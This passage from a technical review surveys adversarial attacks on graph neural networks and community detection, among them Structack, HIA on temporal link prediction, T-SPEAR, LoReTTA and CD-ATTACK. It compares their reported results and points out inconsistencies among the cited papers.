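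A result for DICE is therefore usually evidence about an attacker who knows the classes, not direct evidence about partitions. It does roughly indicate how much a partition that matched the classes perfectly would help an attacker who otherwise chose edges at random. In the Metattack paper, with 5% of edges changed, DICE raised a GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 18.0% on Cora-ML and from 6.4% to 11.2% on the network of political blogs. The strongest form of Metattack raised it to 24.5% and 22.5%. Since 87% of that attack's edits on Cora-ML were of the two kinds that DICE makes, the choice of nodes must account for much of the difference.

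DICE is also weaker than it could be, because about half its edits are deletions, which usually harm a GCN less than additions. Peng and Xu (2026), in *Surrogate as Teacher*, found that a GCN on Cora had 82.4% accuracy after DICE and 81.8% after random edits. An attack can therefore beat DICE without making better use of communities.

### Accuracy and running time

Hussain and colleagues tested Structack on the five graphs from their degree and distance experiments, again adding 5% more edges. They trained a GCN on 10% of the nodes, validated it on another 10% and tested it on the remaining 80%. They repeated this with five random splits and five random model initialisations. The table shows the GCN's average accuracy in per cent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. MinMax is the min-max version of PGD.

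| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | Cora-ML | Political blogs | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Random additions | 72.6 | 80.6 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 85.9 |
| DICE | 70.6 | 80.1 | 80.7 | 82.4 | 83.3 |
| Metattack | 69.2 | 76.8 | 80.0 | 77.0 | did not finish |
| MinMax | 69.0 | 78.5 | 83.4 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| PGD | 63.8 | 75.2 | 80.2 | 83.3 | 82.6 |
| Structack (degree and communities) | 71.9 | 78.5 | 80.1 | 75.7 | 84.8 |

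On the political blogs, Structack did more damage than any other attack, and on Cora-ML it was level with Metattack and PGD. This is a strong result for a method that uses only edges. Metattack also uses the features and some of the labels, and PGD and MinMax need the model's parameters as well. On Citeseer, however, Structack had no effect, even though PGD lowered accuracy by eight percentage points. On Pubmed, Structack lowered the GCN's accuracy by less than two points.

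On Cora, Cora-ML and the political blogs, adding links at random causes almost three-fifths of the accuracy loss that Structack does. Choosing the nodes and links well can account for only the remaining loss, about two-fifths.

Structack's clearest advantage is speed. On Pubmed, which has 44,325 edges, it took 1.7 minutes, compared with about 1,570 minutes for PGD and 2,650 for MinMax. Metattack was still running after three weeks. These three attacks needed more memory than the GPU had, so they ran on CPUs, which probably widened the gap. On Cora, where memory was not a problem, Structack took about 3 seconds, Metattack 7.7 minutes and PGD 12.1 minutes.

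The matching step could become slow on much larger graphs because the Hungarian algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the budget. At a fixed perturbation rate, ten times as many edges could mean a thousand times as much work. The attacker can use the partition to avoid this, because two nodes in the same community have the same similarity to every other node and are therefore interchangeable. The attacker then only has to decide how many edges to place between each pair of communities.

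### How much the partition adds

Structack changes both which nodes receive edges and how those nodes are paired. Hussain and colleagues tried all 24 combinations of six selection methods and four linking methods, including random selection and random linking, which lets us separate the two effects. The table again shows the GCN's accuracy in per cent.

| Nodes selected by | Linked by | Citeseer | Cora | Cora-ML | Political blogs | Pubmed |
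|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Chance | 72.6 | 80.6 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 85.9 |
| Chance | Communities | 73.1 | 80.4 | 82.2 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Low degree | Chance | 71.9 | 79.6 | 80.5 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
| Low degree | Communities | 71.9 | 78.5 | 80.1 | 75.7 | 84.8 |
| Low degree | Distance | 71.7 | 78.8 | 80.2 | 78.9 | 84.6 |
| Low degree | Katz similarity | 71.3 | 79.0 | 80.2 | 76.3 | 84.3 |

On the four citation networks, the partition adds little to the attack. Linking randomly chosen nodes by community lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and on Citeseer accuracy goes up. Linking low-degree nodes at random lowers accuracy by 0.8 to 1.7 points. Linking them by community instead lowers it by a further 1.1 points on Cora, 0.4 on Cora-ML and 0.3 on Pubmed, but has no further effect on Citeseer. These gains are small even though the communities in Cora-ML, Pubmed and Citeseer match the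 labels fairly well.

The political blogs are the exception. There, using the partition to choose links lowers accuracy by 3.6 points with random nodes and 6.8 points with low-degree nodes, while choosing low-degree nodes but linking them at random lowers it by only 1.1 points. One likely reason is that the blogs have only two labels while Cora has seven, so a rule that avoids same-label pairs improves on chance more on the blogs.

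Another likely reason is the size of the budget. The blog network has 16,714 edges, so a rate of 5% allows 835 new ones. These would take 1,670 different nodes, but the network has only 1,222. Structack must therefore either reuse nodes or add fewer edges, and in both cases it can hardly be selective about degree. Hussain and colleagues do not discuss this case, although their most impressive result comes from this network, where the attack cannot follow its first step as written.

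An attacker can also do about as well without a partition, by using distance or Katz similarity instead. The distance rule links nodes that are many steps apart. Katz similarity counts the walks of every length between two nodes and gives short ones more weight. With low-degree nodes, communities gave the strongest attack on Cora, Cora-ML and the political blogs, while Katz similarity did best on Citeseer and Pubmed. When Hussain and colleagues ranked all 24 combinations across the five graphs, the best seven included all three rules and did not differ significantly from one another, though a test on only five graphs can easily miss real differences. But using the partition is much faster. On Pubmed, the whole attack took 1.7 minutes with communities, 8.1 with distances and 98 with Katz similarity.

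### Few edges or a remote position

The benefit to the attacker of choosing low-centrality nodes depends on how centrality is measured. On Cora with community linking, accuracy was 80.4% when the attack selected nodes at random. Selecting nodes by low centrality reduced it to 78.5% when the measure was degree and 78.9% when it was PageRank, which scores a node by how often a random walker would visit it. Accuracy was 80.0% with closeness, which measures how near a node is to all the others, and 80.2% with eigenvector centrality, which is high for nodes with central neighbours. The attack therefore gained from choosing nodes with few edges but hardly at all from choosing nodes far from the centre of the graph. This fits Hussain and colleagues' explanation that a GCN gives more weight to neighbours of low degree.

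Stronger attacks do not follow the same rule consistently. The Metattack paper found a slight tendency to link low-degree nodes and nodes with longer than average paths between them, but no clear difference from ordinary edges. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that edits by Metattack and Nettack had higher betweenness, closeness and eigenvector centrality than the original edges. The edits themselves may cause part of this difference, because an edge between two distant parts of a graph becomes a shortcut for many shortest paths, even if its endpoints had few edges before.

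The advice is reversed for an attacker who changes features instead of edges. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, proved that the feature change with the largest effect on a GCN without its non-linear function is larger at high-degree nodes, in proportion to the square root of each node's degree, counting its link to itself. This is consistent with Structack. A hub has little influence on any one neighbour, and a new edge to it adds only one direct neighbour, but a change to its features reaches all its neighbours through existing edges.

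### Later attacks on node classifiers

Few later attacks on node classification seem to use a partition. Mafi and colleagues name three attacks in their overview of attacks guided by graph structure, and none of them starts from communities. None of the seven attacks in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* does either, although that study includes a low-compute baseline that picks nodes by degree and features.

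One of the three is *GOttack* (Alom, Ngo and colleagues, 2025), which cites Structack. The attack aims to get one chosen node misclassified. It counts how often each node occupies each of 73 positions, called orbits, in connected patterns of up to five nodes. It then considers linking the target only to nodes whose two most common orbits are 15 and 18. These nodes lie towards the edge of the graph, three or four steps from another end of the pattern. Among these candidates, GOttack makes the edit that most damages a surrogate model, so unlike Structack it needs features and labels. Alom and colleagues chose these two orbits because existing gradient-based attacks often picked such nodes. A partition could narrow the search for a surrogate-based attack in the same way, but this seems untested.

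Other recent work uses groups for different purposes. In *Adversarial Inter-Group Link Injection Degrades the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2022), Hussain, Cao and colleagues added links between nodes that differed in both subgroup and class, which made the predictions less fair without a significant drop in accuracy. The subgroups came with the data, so the attacker did not have to detect them. In *Attacking and Securing Community Detection* (2025), the attacker edits edges to stop an algorithm from finding a community, and no node classifier is involved.

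The lack of successors may reflect how much stronger other attacks have become. *EvA* (2025) reports that heuristics based on degree or centrality do not outperform the best current methods. Peng and Xu trained two surrogates, one of which starts from the clean graph, and chose edits that increased the difference between their predictions. With 5% of edges changed, this attack lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.8% to 67.2% on Cora and from 95.2% to 68.1% on the political blogs. At the same rate, Structack lowered accuracy by about 5 points on Cora and 19 on the blogs. The two studies used different splits, so the comparison is rough, but the gap on Cora is too large for the splits to explain. Peng and Xu's attacker also knows the features, some of the labels and usually the type of model. Structack may still be a reasonable choice for an attacker who knows only the edges, though Hussain and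 colleagues found it easier to notice than most of the attacks they compared it with.

The models under attack have also changed since 2021, when Hussain and colleagues attacked GCNs that used simple features such as word counts. Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, built 24 models whose features came from language models applied to each node's text. Under six edge-poisoning attacks, these models lost a smaller share of their accuracy than a baseline with simple features, especially at high perturbation rates. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to features that already carry much of the information about labels and links. On graphs with informative text, Structack's 2021 results may therefore overstate the harm that an attacker who can change only edges could do to a current model.

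## Choosing nodes by their role inside and between communities in changing networks

Structack adds edges to nodes that have few of them. In a network that changes over time, an attacker can instead look for nodes that are gaining edges quickly or that hold communities together. *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults* (Jeon, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces the High Impact Attack (HIA), which is based on this idea. HIA is designed to degrade link prediction, rather than node classification, in temporal GNNs, which work on networks whose edges carry timestamps.

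The argument for using communities is different in link prediction. The task has no classes, so an edge between communities can't give a node features of the wrong class, but it can still mislead the model about which nodes tend to interact. Gosch and colleagues' objection that an edit may change the correct answer is weaker here, because HIA edits only the history on which the victim trains and doesn't change the later edges that the victim must predict.

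### How temporal GNNs predict links

A temporal graph is a list of events (u, v, t), such as "user u edited page v at time t". Lee, Lee and Shin (2023) describe in *Spear and Shield* how the Temporal Graph Network (TGN), a widely used model, processes such a list. TGN summarises each node's past in a list of numbers called the node's memory. When u and v interact, TGN combines their memories with the time since u's last event and any edge features to form a message. A small recurrent network then uses the message to update u's memory. TGN updates v's memory in the same way.

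To predict whether u and v will interact at time t, TGN computes a representation of each node from its memory and its past neighbours, giving each neighbour a learned weight. A classifier then turns the two representations into a score between 0 and 1, the edge likelihood. A false event therefore does harm both by adding a false neighbour and by altering both nodes' memories, which feed into every later message.

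These studies test attacks on three other models. JODIE also has a memory, TGAT relies only on weighted neighbours, and DySAT splits the network's history into snapshots and compares them.

The usual measure of success is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). The model ranks each real edge in the test period among 100 randomly chosen false ones. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the real edge's position, and MRR is the average over all test edges, usually multiplied by 100. If three real edges come first, second and tenth, MRR is 100 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or 53.3. A model that guessed at random would score about 5.

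### T-SPEAR

HIA's main competitor is T-SPEAR, an attack by Lee and colleagues. It poisons the graph only by adding edges and does not use communities. The attacker trains a TGN as a surrogate and adds edges to which the surrogate assigns very low probability, on the theory that these most disrupt what the victim model learns about how the network evolves.

Four constraints are meant to make the edits hard to notice. The attacker has a fixed budget, draws the timestamps of new edges from the same distribution as those of real edges, links only nodes that were active recently, and limits the number of new edges per node. T-SPEAR pairs nodes with the Hungarian algorithm, as Structack does, but minimises the total edge likelihood instead of the similarity between communities. Simply taking the least likely edges would break the limit per node, because the same few nodes appear in many of them.

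Lee and colleagues tested T-SPEAR on four datasets and four victim models, adding 30% more edges. The attack lowered MRR by an average of 18.9% relative to its value without an attack. Adding random edges lowered it by 14.7%, linking low-degree nodes by 16.3%, and linking low-PageRank nodes by 16.4%. The last two methods follow Structack's principle and need no surrogate model, so training one added only about 2.5 percentage points to the drop.

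### How HIA selects nodes

HIA's attacker sees the whole training history but knows nothing about the victim model except its task. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that assuming access to the complete history is generous and makes their results an upper bound. Many other attacks assume the attacker knows even more. According to *MemFreezing* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025), most attacks on temporal GNNs give the attacker complete knowledge of the graph, whereas a real attacker could not know about edges that form after the attack.

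The attacker first trains a TGN surrogate, which supplies edge likelihoods. A separate small network turns each node's representation into an importance score, though Jeon and colleagues do not say what that network learns to predict. The attacker then divides the graph into communities with the Leiden algorithm and looks for nodes with two kinds of role.

"High-attraction" nodes are those whose degree is growing fast within their own community. The growth rate is

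Δdᵥ(t) = [dᵥ(t) − dᵥ(t − Δt)]/Δt

where dᵥ(t) is the degree of node v at time t and Δt is the length of a chosen time window. A page that went from 10 edges to 40 within the window ranks above an old hub that went from 500 to 505. Jeon and colleagues prefer growth to degree because a hub may owe its edges to a period that no longer matters for future links.

Bridge nodes lie on many shortest paths between communities. HIA finds them by betweenness centrality:

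C_B(v) = Σ σₛₜ(v)/σₛₜ

The sum runs over pairs of nodes s and t, σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths between them, and σₛₜ(v) is the number of those paths that pass through v. In the graph of two triangles joined by one edge, each end of the connecting edge has a betweenness of 6 if each pair counts once, because it lies on the only shortest path from each of the other two nodes in its triangle to each of the three nodes in the other triangle. The other four nodes have a betweenness of 0. If an attacker adds an edge between two of those four nodes, one from each triangle, the betweenness of each original bridge node drops from 6 to 2.

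A node can have high betweenness without connecting communities. The hub of a star-shaped community with ten members around it lies on the shortest path between all 45 pairs of them, even if it has no edge to any other community. Jeon and colleagues write that they favour nodes with high betweenness between communities, but their formula counts all pairs of nodes, including pairs within the same community.

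To rank the nodes, HIA combines three quantities:

Impact(v) = 0.5 × degree growth + 0.3 × betweenness + 0.2 × degree within the community

Suppose each quantity runs from 0 to 1. A growing node with values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6 scores 0.60, and a perfect bridge with values of 0.2, 1.0 and 0.3 scores 0.46. Growing nodes would tend to rank above bridges in a single list, so HIA reserves 60% of the budget for high-attraction nodes and 40% for bridge nodes.

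The weights make sense only if the three quantities are on a common scale. In a graph of 9,000 nodes, raw betweenness can reach the millions, while growth per second would be a tiny fraction. Jeon and colleagues do not describe any rescaling, and without it betweenness would almost entirely outweigh the other two quantities. They also do not say how they handle timestamps when running Leiden. Modularity does not account for time, so an attacker must choose between one partition of the whole history and a new partition for each period.

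### Which edges HIA deletes and adds

HIA deletes an edge if the surrogate gives it a likelihood above the 85th percentile for existing training edges and at least one of its endpoints is important. The paper's text describes an important endpoint as a high-attraction or bridge node, but the formula uses the surrogate's importance score and a threshold whose value the paper does not give.

HIA adds an edge if the surrogate gives it a likelihood below the 10th percentile for a large random sample of unconnected node pairs. The WIKI dataset, which records edits to Wikipedia, has 8,227 users and 1,000 pages, so roughly 800,000 of its more than eight million possible pairs would qualify. The Impact score presumably narrows these down, but the formula for additions includes neither the score nor the communities. An added edge may therefore lie within a community or between two, and Jeon and colleagues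 do not report how many of their edits were between communities.

The deletion threshold also limits how many edges an attacker can delete. Only 15% of existing edges lie above the 85th percentile, so if an attacker makes the full 30% of edge changes allowed, at least half must be additions.

### Results

Jeon and colleagues tested HIA on five datasets: WIKI, Reddit, MOOC (students using online course material), LastFM (music listening) and Bitcoin (ratings of trust between traders). They trained on the first 70% of each history, validated on the next 15% and tested on the last 15%. The victim models were TGN, JODIE, DySAT and TGAT. They compared HIA with T-SPEAR, random edits, three rules based on graph statistics, and two gradient-based methods, TGA and TDAP, that need access to the victim model. All results are averages over five random seeds.

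With 30% of edges edited, HIA lowered MRR by an average of 35.55% relative to the value without an attack, compared with 23.70% for T-SPEAR, 22.05% for TDAP, 21.06% for TGA and 14.69% for random edits. HIA's figure is the mean over 20 combinations of dataset and victim model, although the abstract describes the drop as "up to" 35.55%. The individual drops range from 16% for TGAT on Reddit to 65% for JODIE on WIKI.

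The table shows the MRR of TGN under the main attacks.

| Dataset | No attack | Random edits | T-SPEAR | HIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIKI | 80.5 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 46.3 |
| Reddit | 72.6 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 49.5 |
| MOOC | 61.8 | 55.4 | 48.2 | 38.0 |
| LastFM | 26.7 | 24.2 | 23.1 | 18.6 |
| Bitcoin | 29.3 | 25.8 | 24.3 | 20.1 |

HIA produced the lowest score in all 20 combinations, but its margin over the other attacks varies widely. On WIKI, it reduced TGN's score from 80.5 to 46.3, nearly 14 points below the score under T-SPEAR. On Reddit, HIA lowered TGN's score by 23 points, but random edits alone lowered it by 21. The 1.7-point difference is smaller than the 1.8-point spread that Jeon and colleagues report for HIA's score there.

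A relative drop can also hide how poorly the victim model performed before the attack. TGAT's score on LastFM fell 32%, from 9.4 to 6.4. Guessing scores about 5, so the attack removed most of the model's very small advantage over guessing.

### How much the communities contribute

Jeon and colleagues removed or replaced parts of HIA to see what each contributed. They ran these tests mainly on WIKI with TGN as the victim, still editing 30% of edges. The surrogate was also a TGN, which should favour the attacker.

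| Version of the attack | MRR of TGN on WIKI |
|---|---|
| Full HIA | 46.31 |
| High-attraction nodes only | 46.83 |
| Bridge nodes only | 47.90 |
| No community detection | 50.12 |
| Deletions only | 50.88 |
| Additions only | 52.45 |
| Nodes selected at random | 55.93 |
| Nodes selected by degree | 63.39 |
| No attack | 80.50 |

Without community detection, HIA lowers TGN's score to 50.12 instead of 46.31, so the partition accounts for about 4 of the 34 points that TGN loses under the full attack. The version without it still beats T-SPEAR by about 10 points, so most of HIA's lead on this dataset comes from something else. Selecting nodes at random still caused most of the damage, lowering TGN's score by almost 25 points, presumably because the surrogate still chose the edits.

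The effect of the partition is probably real. Jeon and colleagues report a spread of 2.1 for the full attack but give no spread for the reduced versions. If 2.1 is a standard deviation over the five runs and the reduced versions vary as much, the gap of 3.8 points is about 2.9 standard errors. On the same assumptions, the single-role versions' gaps of 0.5 and 1.6 points are only 0.4 and 1.2 standard errors. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that combining the two roles helps, or that 60/40 is the best split. An attacker could apparently do almost as well by targeting only the growing nodes or only the bridges.

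Four points is more than the partition added to Structack on the citation networks (at most 1.1 points), but HIA edited 30% of edges and Structack 5%. HIA also works best on WIKI, where it causes an average relative drop of 52%, compared with 29% to 37% on the other four datasets. Nobody has published the same comparison for another dataset or victim model, so the partition could add more or nothing in other settings.

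Standard modularity is also not well suited to WIKI, because the graph's edges join only users to pages. It subtracts an expected number of edges for every pair of nodes in a community, including pairs of users and pairs of pages, which cannot have an edge. A version of modularity designed for two kinds of nodes might find different communities.

The comparison with simpler ways of selecting nodes covers all five datasets, but its results are less consistent. On LastFM, selecting nodes by degree left TGN at 16.21, lower than HIA's 18.58, although Jeon and colleagues write that HIA's score "consistently outperforms" the simple rules. On Reddit, selecting nodes at random left TGN at 68.31, while the fully random edits in the main experiment left it at 51.27. If the surrogate was still used to choose edits in the first case, it made the attack much weaker on that graph. Otherwise, it is unclear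 why two random attacks differ by 17 points.

### Deletions and the comparison with T-SPEAR

HIA deletes edges and T-SPEAR does not, which may explain more of the gap between them than their choice of nodes does. *LoReTTA* (Pal, Bachina and colleagues, 2025) deleted 30% of the training edges on the same Wikipedia data, using simple rules that needed neither a surrogate nor a partition. TGN again scored 80.5 without an attack. Its score fell to 50.5 with a rule based on degree, 53.0 with one based on PageRank, and 49.0 with one that deleted the edges whose endpoints had the smallest product of degrees. HIA's 46.3 is only slightly lower, and its deletions-only version, at 50.9, is no better than these rules.

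That version did slightly more damage even though it may have made fewer changes. If Jeon and colleagues kept the 85th-percentile threshold, it could delete at most 15% of edges, half the budget of the additions-only version. For the GCNs in earlier experiments, additions usually did more harm than deletions. Link prediction may differ because the model predicts new edges from past ones. If people who edit a page tend to return to it, deleting the record of their earlier edits removes the best evidence for predicting their next one.

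Deleting edges can also improve a model's performance. Pal and colleagues found that deleting edges by simple rules from a network of emails at the energy company Enron raised TGN's score from 27.9 to between 41 and 54.

T-SPEAR may also be a weaker baseline than its place in HIA's results suggests. Lee and colleagues added false edges to the training, validation and test periods. When Pal and colleagues poisoned only the training period, as HIA does, TGN scored 69.8 on Wikipedia under T-SPEAR, the same as under random additions. On their other three datasets, TGN's scores under the two attacks were within half a point of each other.

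The T-SPEAR scores that HIA is compared with do not seem to come from this training-only setting. For TGN on WIKI, Jeon and colleagues' scores for T-SPEAR and the three rules based on graph statistics are identical to those in Lee and colleagues' paper, including the reported spread. For JODIE on Reddit, Jeon and colleagues give averages of 37.4 without an attack, 23.8 after random edits, 29.3, 26.2 and 26.6 after the three rules, and 22.8 after T-SPEAR. Lee and colleagues had reported the same six averages for JODIE, but on a different dataset, MOOC, and they did not test Reddit. This can hardly be a coincidence, and Jeon and colleagues do not explain it.

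Correcting the comparison would favour HIA on Wikipedia, where its lead over T-SPEAR would grow from 14 points to more than 23, but not on MOOC. There, Pal and colleagues found that T-SPEAR reduced TGN's score to 32.1 and random additions reduced it to 31.9, both lower than the 38.0 TGN scored under HIA. The studies may have prepared the data or trained the models differently, although TGN scored 61.8 without an attack in both. HIA's average lead of 12 percentage points over T-SPEAR is therefore uncertain until someone runs both attacks under the same conditions.

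The large budget limits how far the results apply in practice. If the 30% refers to training edges, it comes to about 33,000 edits on WIKI, and few attackers could falsify that much of a network's history. Jeon and colleagues report that the damage levels off near this rate and that HIA clearly beats simple rules at 10% on WIKI, but they tested the partition only at 30%. They report two measures of stealth but ran no anomaly detector. They also left defences to future work, including T-SHIELD, which Lee and colleagues published alongside T-SPEAR.

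HIA's speed is also hard to judge. On WIKI, HIA took 12 seconds to generate an attack on TGN and T-SPEAR took 22, but HIA's time excludes training the surrogate. Pal and colleagues included that step and measured 4,299 seconds for T-SPEAR on the same dataset.

### Later attacks on temporal GNNs

No independent replication of HIA seems to have appeared by December 2026, and neither of the two closest later attacks uses a partition.

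Pal and colleagues' own attack, LoReTTA, came out in the same month as HIA, and they compared it with 11 competitors that did not include HIA. LoReTTA scores edges by one of 16 rules, deletes the highest-scoring ones and replaces them with edges between nodes that had never interacted, while keeping every node's degree nearly constant. Some of the rules identify moments when the most important nodes change quickly, which is similar to HIA's use of degree growth. LoReTTA reduced MRR by 29.47% on average, but on a different set of datasets from HIA's.

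On Wikipedia, LoReTTA did less damage to TGN than deletion alone. TGN scored 54.1 under LoReTTA's best version and 49.0 under the best simple deletion rule. Pal and colleagues suggest that community structure explains the difference. Wikipedia's editors mostly keep to one subject area, so deleting edges within an area removes what the model most needs. The replacement edges often join different areas, which may help the model generalise. If so, an attacker would do better on this graph to use the partition to choose edges to delete than to add edges between communities. Pal and colleagues did not partition the graph to check this. A test could delete equal numbers of edges within and between communities, then repeat the comparison with added edges.

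LoReTTA was also tested with access to only part of the history. After an attack by one version, TGN scored 57.2 on Wikipedia when the attacker had 20% of the training data and 58.3 when it had 80%. Versions that delete edges at nodes with high degree or PageRank were weaker with more data. HIA's need for the complete history may therefore matter less than it seems. However, HIA uses betweenness and communities, which both depend on the structure of the whole graph, and nobody has measured how well it works with partial data.

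*Exploiting Temporal Importance for Adversarial Attacks on Dynamic Graphs* (Budi and Amagasa, workshop paper, March 2026) presents an attack that chooses edits by when they take effect. It edits snapshots of the network, favouring early ones, because their edits have more time to spread through the model, and those whose edges tend to persist. The attacker can compute gradients through the model and knows which links the model must predict. On a network of 167 employees and 22,000 emails, 50 edits lowered one model's accuracy score by 60%, about 6 percentage points more than the same method without time weighting.

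The advantage did not hold in other cases. On Reddit, the weighting made the attack slightly weaker against that model and halved its effect on another. The weighting was meant to place 69% of the edits in early snapshots, but the gradients led the attack to place 70% in late ones. HIA's weights are also fixed, with degree growth always making up half the score. Jeon and colleagues chose these weights in preliminary tests but did not report how others performed.

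## Hiding a community or a signature, as distinct from degrading a classifier

In the attacks described so far, the attacker uses communities to choose which edges to edit and aims to make a model's predictions worse. An attacker may instead want to hide a community from someone who partitions the network. Both goals often involve edges between communities, but an edit can achieve one without helping the other.

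In a network of eight separate triangles, with 24 nodes and 24 edges, the partition with the highest modularity makes each triangle a community. Suppose an attacker in one triangle adds an edge to another. With 25 edges in total, merging the two linked triangles increases modularity, as explained earlier, so the best partition puts all six nodes in one community, and the attacker's triangle is no longer a separate community. The edit does not change the predictions of the sign-of-the-average classifier from the earlier example. If every node in both triangles has the feature +1, no average changes. If the nodes in the second triangle have −1 instead, the averages at the two ends of the new edge fall from 1 to 0.5 in absolute value but keep their signs.

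An attack can also degrade the classifier without hiding the community. Suppose one triangle contains two +1 nodes and one −1 node, and the attacker deletes the edge between the two +1 nodes. Their averages fall from 1/3 to 0, so the model can no longer classify them, but the three nodes remain connected and still form one community.

### DICE and other early methods

*Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* (Waniek, Michalak and colleagues, 2016) presents DICE, a method designed to help a group escape community detection. With a budget of b edits, the members delete d edges among themselves and add b − d edges to outsiders. On Facebook, this means unfriending some members and sending friend requests to classmates, neighbours or even strangers. The members don't need to know the rest of the network or compute a partition.

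The idea comes from modularity, which both kinds of edit tend to lower. However, a lower score hides a community only when a different partition scores higher. In the earlier graph of two joined triangles, adding a second connecting edge or deleting an edge inside one triangle lowers Q, but the two triangles are still the best partition.

Waniek and colleagues call a group exposed if the detection algorithm returns exactly that group as a community. They also proposed two scores for how well a group is hidden, which later studies still use. For a partition into K communities, these are

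spread = (communities containing members − 1) / ((K − 1) × most members in any one community)

blending = non-members who share a community with a member / all non-members

The spread and blending scores both run from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean better concealment. After the edit to the eight triangles, the attacker's three nodes are all in the same community, one of seven, so their spread is 0. They share that community with three of the 21 non-members, so their blending score is 0.14. The triangle is no longer exposed, but it is not well hidden. The blending score can also mislead, because if an algorithm fails and puts every node in one community, every group gets a perfect 1.

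Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Multiscale Evolutionary Perturbation Attack on Community Detection*, distinguish attacks on a whole partition, on one community and on one node's membership. They credit Nagaraja with first posing the problem of hiding a community, which he did by adding edges at nodes chosen for their centrality. Fionda and Pirrò later proposed a score that rewards splitting a group across many communities while keeping its members reachable from one another. Chen and colleagues object that the score encourages extra communities, which may make the attack easier to notice. Their method uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates lists of edits and keeps the most damaging. They found that edits developed against Louvain also misled other detection algorithms.

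### CD-ATTACK

DICE chooses its edges at random and ignores node features. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Community Detection by Hiding Individuals*, introduced CD-ATTACK, which learns which edges to edit. The attacker gets no feedback from the detection algorithm and so trains a surrogate. This is a two-layer GCN that gives each node a probability of belonging to each of K communities. It needs no labels, because its training minimises the normalised cut:

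(1/K) Σₖ cut(Vₖ)/vol(Vₖ)

Here cut(Vₖ) is the number of edges leaving community k, and vol(Vₖ) is the sum of its nodes' degrees. For the two joined triangles, the ratio is 1/7 for each community, so the normalised cut, which is their average, is about 0.14. A second connecting edge raises it to 2/8, or 0.25. Unlike modularity, this measure includes no comparison with chance, and a single community containing every node would score a perfect 0. Li and colleagues therefore add a penalty that favours distinct communities of similar size.

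A second neural network proposes edits, and the two networks train in turn. The second network is rewarded for separating the two target nodes with the most similar community probabilities, and penalized for changing the representations of nodes across the graph. On small graphs, it splits its budget evenly between deletions and additions. On large graphs, it only deletes, because there are too many possible additions to consider.

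Li and colleagues tested CD-ATTACK with a budget of ten edits. They divided each network into ten communities and chose ten target nodes from each. On a network of 5,304 co-authors from the DBLP bibliography, CD-ATTACK reached a spread of 13.7% and a blending score of 52.0%. DICE reached 6.4% and 41.4%, and a modularity-based attack reached 7.3% and 44.9%. The paper gives no scores for the unedited network, so we can compare the attacks but can't tell how much any of them changed the scores.

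The spread scores are easier to interpret as arrangements of ten people. They must be for groups of ten, because a single group of 100 targets could not score above 10% with ten communities. A spread of about 14% could mean that the ten people are split among six communities, with four still together in the largest.

The attack transferred unevenly to detectors that Li and colleagues had not used in training. On a network of payments between Tencent users, it raised the blending score against one detector to 65%, compared with 45% for DICE. But its spread there was 5.6%, the same as for DICE and below the modularity-based attack's 10%.

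In one case, CD-ATTACK separated the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Sumit Chopra by deleting a single edge that touched neither of them. This resembles an influencer attack on a classifier, and it shows that DICE can miss useful edits because it changes only edges with an endpoint in the group.

### Edits within a few steps of the target

*Attacking and Securing Community Detection* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) restricts each target to editing edges within its own k-hop neighbourhood, because a real person could rarely delete a link between two strangers. Its version of CD-ATTACK gives each permitted edit an adjustable priority, uses gradients to raise the priority of edits that separate the targets, and then makes the highest-ranked edits within the budget. On Flickr, a network of 89,250 images, this took 1.4 hours, compared with 84 hours for the 2020 method.

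The table shows blending scores on the network of 5,304 co-authors. Without edits, the score was 34.1%.

| Edits allowed within | DICE | CD-ATTACK (2025 version) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 36.2% | 44.9% |
| 2 steps | 39.3% | 58.6% |
| 3 steps | 42.8% | 63.4% |

The stronger attack depends heavily on reach. Its spread score also rose, from 3.6% without edits to 6.1% with a reach of one step and 8.4% with a reach of three. For a group of ten, 3.6% roughly corresponds to six members in one community and the rest in two others. At 8.4%, about four would still be together, so even the best attack only partly breaks up a group.

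Niu and colleagues also built a defence that edits the attacked graph before community detection, deleting edges between nodes with dissimilar features and adding edges between similar ones. *RobustECD* (2019) had already proposed reversing attacks like DICE by adding edges inside communities and removing edges between them. Other defences can certify that a limited number of edits will not change the detected communities.

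They then treated attack and defence as a leader-follower game, in which the attacker moves first and takes the defender's best response into account. On the co-author network, the defence reduced the blending score from 44.9% to 35.7%, which removed about 86% of the attack's effect. When the attacker anticipated the defence, the score after the defence was 41.0%, so about 64% of the effect remained. Results were similar with Louvain as the partitioning algorithm.

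In one example, the simple attack moved the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to another community by deleting his link to a very similar author, and the defence restored the link. The attacker who anticipated the defence made two edits involving less similar authors, and the defence did not reverse them. Niu and colleagues describe the strongest edits as easily detected, but they measured only how well the defence undid them and did not run a detector with a known false-alarm rate. The game therefore does not show that local edits escape notice.

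Six of the paper's other scores are identical to ones that Li and colleagues reported in 2020 for attacks with the same names on a different graph. The paper's scores are for Photos, a network of products that Amazon customers often bought together, and the 2020 scores are for a network of 20,814 co-authors. In both, the spread and blending scores are 6.91% and 50.77% for DICE, 7.04% and 53.67% for the modularity-based attack, and 8.11% and 57.62% for CD-ATTACK. The match needs an explanation, but Niu and colleagues do not comment on it. Their results on the smaller co-author network are safer evidence because they differ from the 2020 scores.

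### FCom-DICE: changing features as well as edges

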